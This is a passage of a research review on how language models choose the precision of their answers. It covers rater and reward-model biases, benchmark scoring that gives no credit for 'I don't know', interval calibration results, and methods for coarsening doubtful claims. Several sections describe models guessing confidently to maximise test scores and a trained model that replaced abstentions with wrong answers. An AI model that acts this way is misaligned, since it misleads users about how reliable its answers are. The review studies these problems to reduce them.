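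*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's output. Marking individual doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at spotting its errors. When the marks showed how uncertain the links between claims were, people checked fewer outside sources, perhaps because they relied on the marks instead.

The effect of abstention also varies between users. In a preregistered experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, 2026), participants made a series of financial decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of its advice, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. Wolczynski's explanation is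 that self-described experts tire of reconciling the AI's view with their own, so they welcome it when the AI sometimes abstains.

An assistant that never abstains may also discourage its users from abstaining. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people questions and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions but were correct about a third as often as people without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors restored some of their caution, but far from all of it.

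### What raters see

Some developers and researchers have told raters to prefer specific answers. Goren and colleagues point to the rating guidelines for two of Google's conversational systems, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2022, which led raters to prefer specific replies because these make a conversation more engaging. Researchers in two later studies, from 2024 and 2025, gave similar instructions for factual questions, telling both human raters and language models acting as judges to favour the more specific answer. Raters who follow such instructions reward detail even if they don't prefer it themselves.

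Without such a rule, raters still respond to how sure an answer sounds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhou and others, which found that the human raters behind preference datasets are biased against expressions of uncertainty. A 2026 study by Ibrahim and others supports this conclusion. Hosking and others found in 2024 that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. This held both when the experimenters made answers more assertive and when they measured how assertive the answers already were.

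Length may add to the effect. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites an experiment in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, regardless of how accurate the model was. These findings support the claim that raters overlook errors, but they concern tone and length rather than precision. They don't show whether a rater would choose an assertive but coarse answer, such as "It was definitely the 1930s", over a hesitant but precise one, such as "possibly 1931".

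Many votes also come from volunteers on arenas, public sites where users compare two anonymous assistants. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. When three experts reviewed 100 votes from *Search Arena* (2025), a similar site for assistants that search the web, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

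### What reward models learn

A reward model can turn a slight bias among raters into a consistent one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers. A sensible reward model would rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

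All five models significantly preferred unhedged wrong answers to the same answers with a hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. The hedges did not change the grain size of the answers, so these results measure a bias against hedging, not against coarse answers.

Fein and colleagues largely removed the bias against hedged answers. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, then deleted the component of activity along the difference between the two averages before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could pick the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't. The models evidently had some information about their own reliability, but the general bias against hedging had kept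 it from showing in their scores.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model write vaguer versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology. Three people and four reward models judged each pair of answers. The reward models chose the vague answer much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

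So people did favour specific answers, as the mechanism assumes, but the reward models had not learned to. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less when producing training data, because such statements are harder to prove false. The vague answers may also have scored higher because they covered more topics. On the benefits of exercise, for example, the specific answer explained how exercise reduces a type of fat, while the vague one said that it helps with weight, health and well-being. Those answers differ in scope, whereas "1931" and "the 1930s" differ only in precision. The study also did not test whether people would accept an error in exchange for detail.

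On this evidence, raters could give a confident but vague answer a very high score. Training on human preferences gives assistants a clearer incentive to sound confident than to be precise.

A preference for detail could also come from an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to a correct general phrase and an incorrect specific one. Smaller models gave the general phrase a higher probability, while larger models gave the specific phrase a higher one. The paper suggests that larger models have learned the style of Wikipedia and news articles, which are usually specific. If so, an assistant could tend towards unsupported detail before any rater has seen its answers.

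### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also judge models by their scores on standard tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests encourage models to state falsehoods, because most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being correct, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy even if *p* is tiny, as it is for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

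Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

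$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and with 90% it costs nine. This gives the model an explicit confidence criterion, like the one Goldsmith and colleagues think people set for themselves.

Kalai and colleagues mention grain size only in passing. They say that a bluffing student writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". But whether a test rewards the exact date also depends on how it marks coarse answers. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to 30 September, 40% to some day in September and 80% to some day in autumn. Its expected scores are:

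| Scoring rule | "30 September" | "In September" | "In autumn" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact day counts, no penalty | **0.10** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the exact day counts, 50% target | −0.80 | −1 | −1 | **0** |
| Any correct answer counts, 50% target | −0.80 | −0.20 | **0.60** | 0 |

The first rule rewards guessing. Adding a penalty stops the guessing, but abstaining then scores best, even though the model could have given the season. Only the third rule makes "in autumn" the best of these four replies, and even that rule is incomplete, because "some time in the year" would score a full point. A test meant to reward a useful grain has to credit informativeness as well as penalise errors.

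The claim that scoring leads models to guess is partly a mathematical argument and partly a hypothesis about how developers respond to tests. Training experiments support the claim, since models guess less when the reward changes. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced incorrect answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

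*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely abstained. It was trained with a reward of one point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for an error. After training, the model abstained on 55% of the questions in a test about fairly obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. As a result, its wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about 27%.

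A model that maximizes this reward should abstain on every question, since admitting uncertainty always earns the full point. The model abstained much less often than that, so a scoring rule's incentives don't fully determine what a model learns. An assistant trained on tests that reward guessing might likewise guess less often than would maximize its score.

### When errors are visible

Users notice some errors in an assistant's answers, but small errors affect their choices much less than large ones. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates from arena votes that a user picks an answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, and almost never picks one scored 0. A perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, and 54% of the time on prompts that tend to attract long, heavily formatted answers. About 16% of users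 seem to give accuracy no weight, although that figure depends on the statistical model's assumptions. One wrong date in an otherwise good biography would probably lose an assistant few votes.

Raters also penalize errors they can see without research. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that human judges choose an answer about 10 percentage points less often when its citations don't match its reference list. A reader can spot such a mismatch on the page, but checking whether a cited source supports a claim takes much longer.

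Users also respond to feedback about accuracy. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI checked the advice people received from an expert. When the expert made errors, people trusted the expert less and were less willing to return. These effects were moderate (η² between 0.08 and 0.15). *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* draws on earlier research to argue that feedback about an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate.

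Raters may not check answers even when they have the means to, because checking takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who reviewed an AI's suggested labels had a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work. Offering extra pay to the best performers made no meaningful difference.

A reference answer would spare raters that effort. Nobody seems to have tested whether raters who have one still favour the finer of two answers, but participants in Yaniv and Foster's ranking studies were in much the same position. They knew the true values, and most still preferred a narrow range that just missed the truth to a broad one that contained it. Reference answers should therefore stop raters from rewarding wild guesses, but raters might still reward narrow answers that are slightly wrong.

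## Tests of how precisely language models answer

If raters and tests reward confidence and detail, models should tend to answer more precisely than their knowledge allows. Researchers can check this by testing models' interval estimates the same way they test people's.

### Numerical intervals

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for a best guess and a 95% interval for each of 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They calculated the true values from raw data so that models couldn't repeat a published figure. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering. The best models did about as well as Yaniv and Foster's participants, whose 95% intervals contained the true value 43% of the time.

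Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hit rate of 43%, compared with just under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The typical error of its best guesses was 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku. Longer reasoning made intervals wider relative to the best guess but did not significantly raise the hit rate.

Some of the misses may be due to vague questions, such as what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness". The answer depends on the cutoff for "extremely high", but a model that detected this ambiguity should have given a wider interval.

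Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on science competition questions that call for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10<sup>13</sup>). The models gave intervals in powers of ten, and their 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The penalties are interval scores, which increase with both width and misses, so lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because misses are penalized more heavily at higher confidence levels.

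| Requested confidence | Hit rate, stated interval | Hit rate, interval from model's probabilities | Penalty, stated interval | Penalty, interval from model's probabilities | Penalty, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Asking for more confidence barely changed how often the intervals contained the truth, and Yaniv and Foster's participants responded similarly little when asked for 95% intervals. For the third column, Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the answers to which the model assigned the highest probabilities. These intervals contained the truth much more often, so the probabilities held information about the model's uncertainty that was missing from its stated intervals. People are also better at judging a given interval than at producing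 one. At the 90% level, however, the harm from the extra width of the probability-based intervals outweighed the benefit.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model producing an interval behaves as if it uses only part of its beliefs, containing a fixed share β of the probability. If it gives a perfect interval for that part at confidence level *c*, its hit rate will be β*c*. With β = 0.65, the predicted hit rates are 59%, 62% and 64%, close to those in the table. This explanation resembles the idea that people think of only a few possible values when they make an interval. It fits the pattern, but other explanations might too.

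The corrected intervals in the last column come from conformal prediction, which widens new intervals according to how far earlier ones missed. Epstein and colleagues measured the misses on questions with known answers and extended both ends of every new interval by the same amount. At the 99% level, this cut the penalty by more than half, even though the score penalizes the extra width.

Hobor and colleagues used a version that multiplies widths instead. They divided each error by the width of its interval, much as Yaniv and Foster did to get the normalised error, and found the value that 95% of these ratios fell below. If that value is 3, each new interval extends three times the original width on either side of the best guess, which makes it six times as wide. After this correction, most hit rates were close to 95%. Yaniv and Foster did the same kind of calculation to find that people's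 intervals needed to be 17 times as wide. The correction works only on average, and only if new questions resemble the earlier ones. It also doesn't change the best guess, so a model whose best guesses are poor gets intervals that contain the answer as often as they should but are too wide to be useful.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Since larger models had higher hit rates, the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

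### Questions with several correct answers

Most questions people ask an assistant call for a name, a place or a date rather than an interval. Ordinary tests compare the answer with a reference answer at a single grain size, usually the finest. If the reference answer for a music school's headquarters is "Barbican Centre", a model that answers "London" gets no credit.

Yona and colleagues introduced a test of 12,452 questions that accepts answers at several grains. Each question has about three correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". A language model wrote the coarser answers with the help of short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers checked a sample of 358 answers by hand and found that all were correct, though some were trivial or no coarser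 than the answer before.

For informativeness, the most precise answer scores 1, and each coarser answer on the list scores a fixed fraction of the one before it. This is easy to apply to names, but the scores depend on how many steps someone happened to write down. Going from a town to its county lowers the score by the same proportion as going from the county to the whole country.

Yona and colleagues also proposed response aggregation, a way to produce coarser answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all the replies. For example, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for a professor called Mark Bils. All three were wrong, but they shared the correct year, 1958.

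The tests used two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model. Accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of ordinary replies by only about 5 percentage points, because the models nearly always gave a specific answer. It raised the accuracy of aggregated replies by nearly 20 points. For the smaller model, half of the ordinary replies were wrong at every grain. Aggregation and prompts that allowed "I don't know" each reduced that share to between 35% and 37%. With the "I don't know" prompts, the model abstained on about 20% of questions. With aggregation, it abstained on 7% and gave a correct coarse answer to about 20%.

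The benefit was greatest for obscure subjects. For people and places with few Wikipedia readers, accuracy fell steeply when only the finest-grained answer counted as correct, but levelled off when a correct answer at any grain counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that models contain some information about even very rare subjects, though in less detail. They also warn that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model can answer that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia without any stored information about that person, so some of the correct answers may be guesses.

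Jiang and colleagues add a statistical guarantee to this approach. Their system starts with the most common sampled answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that covers the whole set. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 appears in more samples, because neighbouring years are easier to summarise. The researchers use questions with known answers to choose a share that keeps the error rate below a specified limit with high probability. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o on a difficult test, but the scoring didn't penalise vaguer claims, so the result doesn't mean the smaller model knew more.

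### Coarsening the claims in a long answer

Aggregating whole replies works less well for a biography with dozens of claims. Goren and colleagues therefore coarsen each claim separately, in a method they call Selective Abstraction:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into claims that each state one fact about one thing.
3. It rates its confidence in every claim. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, and rates those too.
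4. The system keeps the most specific version of each claim that clears the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into a new text.

Suppose the model is 60% confident that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, 80% confident of July 1897, and 95% confident of 1897. The new text gives only the year if the threshold is 90%, and the month and year if it is 75%.

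#### Measuring risk and retained information

Raising the threshold removes errors but also information, so Goren and colleagues measure both. They define risk as the share of claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, as judged by an AI agent that searches it for evidence. The agent's judgments agreed well with people's on a sample of 500 claims.

For information, they use the counting measure from the first section. If *N* people are in Wikidata and *n* of them fit the claim, its information is

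$$I = 1 - \frac{\log n}{\log N}$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. A text's total information is the sum of the scores of its distinct claims, and the share retained is the new text's total divided by the original's.

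Each threshold gives one value for risk and one for retained information. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is roughly the average risk across levels of retained information, so a smaller area is better. Goren and colleagues compared Selective Abstraction with simply deleting doubtful claims, using 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects.

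| Model | Biographies: deleting | Biographies: coarsening | Improvement | Other subjects: deleting | Other subjects: coarsening | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 36% | 14.0 | 12.5 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26% | 36.4 | 29.0 | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 17% | 32.4 | 27.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14% | 15.8 | 14.0 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10% | 30.3 | 27.3 | 10% |

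Coarsening did better for all five models on both sets of questions. The average improvement was 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on other subjects, and the largest was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Selective Abstraction had a smaller advantage, about 7% on biographies and 8% on other subjects, over a simpler method in which the models rewrote each doubtful claim once, however they liked.

The text can lose most of its information at high thresholds. In one example, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims were unsupported. A threshold of 75% reduced the unsupported share to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A threshold of 98% reduced the unsupported share to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, and the biography ended with the statement that Cukor was "an older adult" at the end of his life.

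Even so, human and AI judges generally preferred the coarsened texts to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model. To choose the threshold, Goren and colleagues use questions with known answers. They find the lowest threshold at which each claim would have come out correct, then pick one high enough to meet a target risk. In their tests, the actual risk was usually close to the target. But the method depends on the model's confidence ratings, so a false claim with a high rating passes through unchanged.

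#### Claims in the work of agents

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, propose a similar method for agents, which are AI systems that look up evidence and use tools. Their system checks how well the evidence supports each claim, instead of relying on the model's confidence. It can then keep the claim, replace it with a single coarser version, or drop it.

The test used 11,705 claims from answers that GPT-5.4 wrote to 2,280 questions. A supported claim scores 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form. A dropped claim scores 0, and an unsupported one loses a point.

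| Method | Claims kept | Supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete doubtful claims | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Best possible choice for every claim | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Withholding whole answers did worse than leaving them unchanged, because it discarded so many good claims. Most of the improvement came from deleting claims, and coarsening added only 0.011. Coarsening could not help much here because, judging by the last row, only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims in the original answers had a supported coarser version. The answers in the tests by Goren and colleagues mostly contained more errors, and their method could try several coarser versions of each claim.

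The choice of thresholds mattered more than the option to coarsen. With thresholds fixed in advance, the system scored 0.852, hardly better than the original answers, because it coarsened or dropped too many sound claims. Huang and colleagues got the higher score by tuning the thresholds on other answers and requiring reasonable assurance that fewer than 10% of the claims the system kept would be unsupported.

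### Training models to choose the grain

Methods that edit an answer afterwards take extra time and computing power for every question. Training could instead teach a model to choose a suitable grain size when it first answers.

#### Training towards more detail

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the concern that a model may give a vague answer when it could give a precise one. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer "the United States" even though it could correctly name the hospital.

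They first trained models on corrected versions of the models' own answers, replacing correct but coarse answers with finer ones and wrong answers with "I don't know". They then rewarded each answer by its place on a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. An answer at level *j* earns 1/√*j*, so the finest earns 1, the second 0.71 and the third 0.58. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1.

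This reward doesn't encourage reckless precision, because the finest answer is the better choice only if its chance of being correct is at least 85% of the next coarser answer's. For example, if the finest answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the coarser one has a 90% chance, the finest earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 on average and the coarser one earns 0.9 × 0.71 − 0.1 = 0.54.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, accuracy on the test by Yona and colleagues rose from 61% to 75%, and informativeness rose from 53% to 64%. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the model answered 47% of all questions correctly, down from 54%, and about 20% wrongly, down from 47%. It had learned to abstain, so part of the gain in reliability came from answering fewer questions.

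The experiments on telling the time contradict Cohen and colleagues' assumption that people want the most detailed correct answer. Training a model on a more detailed answer can also teach it new information instead of helping it use information it had already learned. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's errors, and 13% were answers much longer than the original model's, possibly because the trained model had learned to associate length with informativeness.

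#### Training on what the model's answers have in common

Ellinger and Groh take the training examples from the model's own answers, so that the model learns to state only what it already seems to know. They asked each model 20 times when and where well-known people were born and died. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers agreed on. If 16 answers named different days in 1879, for example, the target was "1879". If the answers had too little in common, the target was "I don't know". They added a few questions on other subjects, for which the target was the most precise answer that the model could reliably tell apart from 20 wrong ones.

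They scored answers with a utility function based on the logarithmic scale described in the first section. A correct answer earns its informativeness *G*, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs 1 at any grain. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

$$pG - (1-p)$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *G*).

| Answer | Informativeness *G* | Confidence needed to beat "I don't know" |
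|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A model needs to be more confident to give a coarser answer, because a correct coarse answer adds few points while the penalty for an error is always the same. For places, *G* depends on how many of the 1,092 cities in the data fit an answer. It is 0.18 for a continent, 0.51 for a country, 0.80 for a region and 1 for a city.

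Ellinger and Groh trained four open models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters and compared them with a fixed cap on precision, which needs no training. A cap at the year, for instance, turns "14 March 1879" into "1879" and leaves "the 1870s" unchanged. After the test, they chose the cap that gave each model the highest score, which makes the comparison demanding. The best cap for dates was the century for LFM and the year for the others. Scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

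| Model | Accuracy on dates: original | Capped | Trained | Score on dates: original | Capped | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% | 87% | 56% | −74 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | 70% | −24 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% | 84% | 70% | 20 | 29 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | 63% | −3 | 30 | 16 |

Capping Ministral's dates at the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, because its answers often had the right year but the wrong day or month. LFM's results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. When its dates were capped at the century, 87% were correct, but its score was close to zero because naming only the century gives so little information.

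The three smaller models scored higher after training than with the best cap, on both dates and places. The difference was negligible for LFM on dates, and within the margin of error for Qwen on dates and Ministral on places. Gemma scored lower on dates after training than with the cap, by a margin too large to be due to chance. Response aggregation also scored higher than training for Ministral and Qwen on places, though it needs 20 answers to each question.

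Much of the improvement came from avoiding errors. If a wrong answer had scored the same as no answer, training would have lowered Qwen's score on dates and all four models' scores on places. Whether training helped therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

#### When training replaced "I don't know" with errors

Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on kinds of question that were not in the training data, such as who wrote a book or who owns a company. All four were more accurate after training. A language model then compared each trained model's answers with the original's. It ranked a correct answer above an abstention, an abstention above an error, and the more precise of two correct answers above the other. For the three smaller models, it preferred the trained version's answers more often than the original's, but for Gemma it preferred the original's more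 often.

| Gemma's answers | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 36% |
| Wrong | 24% | 61% |
| "I don't know" | 51% | 3% |

Gemma originally abstained on half of these questions, but after training it answered nearly all of them, mostly incorrectly. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original model won, the trained model answered wrongly where the original had abstained.

Ellinger and Groh suspect that the 16-out-of-20 rule contributed, since it trains a model to answer even when some of its samples disagree. The training data may also have contributed. Gemma's samples about famous people usually agreed, so only about 2% of its targets on those people were "I don't know", compared with 22% for LFM. Gemma therefore had few examples of abstaining to learn from, and was then asked questions where it should often have abstained.

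Other results suggest more clearly that the models learned to match grain to confidence. On three sets of other questions, each trained model was more likely to give a coarser answer than the original model's when the original had been less sure. The effect varied widely in strength and was least certain on questions about common misconceptions.

#### Agreement is not truth

Methods that rely on repeated answers can also make errors more consistent. Gemma was asked 20 times when the chemist Harold Urey was born and gave dates in 1898 every time, although he was born in 1893. The training target was therefore "1898", and the trained model gave that year without expressing doubt. It also learned to say that the Kenyan leader Jomo Kenyatta died in Nairobi, when he died in Mombasa.

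Neither coarsening nor response aggregation can fix such errors, because the samples contain the same false claim. Conformal methods use questions with known answers to measure a system's errors, so they can correct for how often this happens overall, but they can't identify whether a particular answer is one of those cases.

### A confidence threshold without a floor

Selective Abstraction follows nearly the same rule as Goldsmith and colleagues' satisficing model of human speakers, in which they give the most precise answer that meets their confidence criterion. The 16-out-of-20 rule is a version of this rule that uses agreement instead of confidence.

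Like people, these systems don't account for how much more likely the coarser answer is to be correct. Suppose 15 of 20 samples agree on a day and 18 agree on the year. The rule selects the year, because 15 is below the threshold. If agreement matched the chance of being correct, the expected score under Ellinger and Groh's utility function would be 0.50 for the day and 0.39 for the year. The rule can also err in the other direction. When exactly 16 samples agree on a century and on nothing finer, it trains the model to name the century, although abstaining would score slightly higher.

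People also seem to have a limit on how coarse an answer they will give, and past that limit they would rather say "I don't know". But Selective Abstraction drops a claim only if no version of it clears the confidence threshold, so it keeps a statement as coarse as "Cukor was an older adult" because that is almost certainly true.

Ellinger and Groh show that without such a limit, empty answers can beat a model's own. They compared the models' answers with generic sentences such as "*Henriade* was written by an author", which are correct but add no information. Under their rule for comparing answers, the generic sentences won more often than they lost against all four models, before and after training. Against the trained Qwen, for example, they won 48% of comparisons and lost 33%. Ellinger and Groh's utility function somewhat discourages empty answers, because a coarser answer needs a higher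 chance of being correct to be worth giving, but it does so in the same way for everyone who asks.

None of these systems adjusts its limit to what the asker needs. "Born in the 1890s" may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a man was old enough to fight in the First World War, but someone who wants to know which of two brothers was older may need the exact year, and would be better served by "I don't know" than by a decade. In several of these systems, the operator can choose how much risk to accept, but not the coarsest answer that would still be useful. None of the systems rounds a high-confidence answer because the asker has no use for the detail, as people do when they tell a stranger the time.

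Apart from the interval studies, most of these tests use encyclopedic facts. Goren and colleagues check claims against Wikipedia, and Ellinger and Groh train mainly on people whom Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. Dates and places have ready-made levels of precision that suit many purposes reasonably well, which makes it easy to overlook what the asker needs. Medical and legal questions may have no obvious set of coarser answers, and a safe but vague reply could leave out the one detail that matters. Goren and colleagues say that such uses would need their own measures of risk and retained information.

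## Which human findings an assistant should follow

Developers have to decide how sure an assistant must be before it answers, and how vague an answer may become before "I don't know" is better. Human habits are only a partial guide. Some give listeners what they need, but others persist only because listeners seldom find out that an answer was wrong.

An assistant should follow a human way of answering if users would still want it to after learning the truth each time and knowing how often answers of that kind were correct. For example, a user with no appointment to keep would still be happy to hear "3:10" at 3:08, but not to be given "95% intervals" that contained the truth less than half the time.

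| Human habit | Would an informed user still want it? |
|---|---|
| Being exact only when the asker needs it | Yes, it saves him effort |
| Valuing a narrower range by the proportion it rules out | Yes, as a default |
| Saying "I don't know" when only a uselessly wide range is safe | Yes, if his needs set the limit |
| Giving wider ranges when larger errors are likely | Yes, it tells him how far off the answer may be |
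| Giving a doubtful answer to avoid sounding ignorant | No |
| Calling a range 90% certain when it is right half the time | No |

### Habits worth following

An assistant should consider the asker's purpose first, as people in France did when they rounded the time less for a stranger who said his watch was wrong. Ackerman and Goldsmith list several things that could set the coarsest acceptable answer, including how much the asker already knows, what he will use the information for and what the speaker expects of herself. An assistant should consider the asker's knowledge and purpose, but not its expectations of itself. A person may avoid a vague answer about her own country's history because it would embarrass her, but her embarrassment doesn't affect how exact a date the listener needs.

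When the purpose is unclear, the assistant needs a general measure of informativeness, and a logarithmic scale is a sensible default. Narrowing a thousand years down to one takes about ten yes-or-no questions if each halves the remaining years. Narrowing them down to twenty takes between five and six, so a twenty-year answer deserves a bit more than half the credit of an exact year. If credit depended instead on the number of years ruled out, a twenty-year answer would earn 98% of the maximum and a fifty-year answer 95%, so the assistant would have almost no reason to be specific.

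But the scale gives even a very wide range a little credit, so it sets no minimum for how informative an answer must be. When every safe answer is too vague to be worth giving, an assistant should say "I don't know", as people tend to do. It can add that it knows the rough period, in case that helps.

The width of a person's range also helps predict the size of her error. Yaniv and Foster found that when a person's range was twice as wide, her error was typically about 1.8 times as large (slopes between 0.82 and 0.84 on logarithmic scales). They point out that the size of an error depends only on what the speaker knows, whereas the ratio of error to width also depends on how bold she chooses to be. An assistant can therefore copy the human habit of widening ranges as errors grow without copying people's boldness.

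Keeping the ratio steady would help users who consult more than one source. Yaniv and Foster suggest, as a question for later research, that people might combine opinions better by giving more weight to the more precise ones. If one source is typically off by five years and another by ten, the usual statistical rule is to give the first four times the weight. This works only if a narrow range means the same thing from both sources. Among people it often doesn't, because some are bolder than others. A developer can measure an assistant's errors over thousands of questions and adjust the widths of its ranges until the ratio is about the same for easy and hard questions.

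### A bridge's opening year

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a certain bridge opened. The assistant's belief about the year follows a bell curve with a mean of 1931 and a standard deviation of six years, so its best guess is 1931, and it expects to be off by about five years.

The table scores four possible answers with a utility function adapted from the one Ellinger and Groh used to test language models. A correct answer *w* years wide scores log(1000/*w*)/log(1000), so an exact year scores 1 and a thousand-year range scores 0. (Their scale goes down to a single day.) A wrong answer scores −*c*, and "I don't know" scores 0.

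| Answer | Chance of being correct | Credit if correct | Expected score, *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 7% | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.40 | −0.87 |
| "The 1930s" | 52% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| "The 1920s or 1930s" | 89% | 0.57 | **0.51** | **0.45** | 0.40 |
| "1901 to 1950" | over 99% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | **0.43** |

The twenty-year answer is best as long as the penalty for an error is below about 0.69, and the fifty-year answer is best above that. "The 1930s" is never the best choice, although many people would probably give it because it includes the best guess, 1931, and so sounds safe. That guess is so close to the start of the decade that there is a 40% chance the bridge opened before 1930. "1926 to 1935" is just as narrow and has a 59% chance of being correct.

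The jump from twenty years to fifty comes from having only four answers to choose from. If the assistant can pick any range centred on 1931, the best is "1920 to 1942" when there is no penalty for errors and "1917 to 1945" when the penalty is 1. The penalty matters less than it appears to in the table, because a bell curve has thin tails and a few extra years remove most of the risk.

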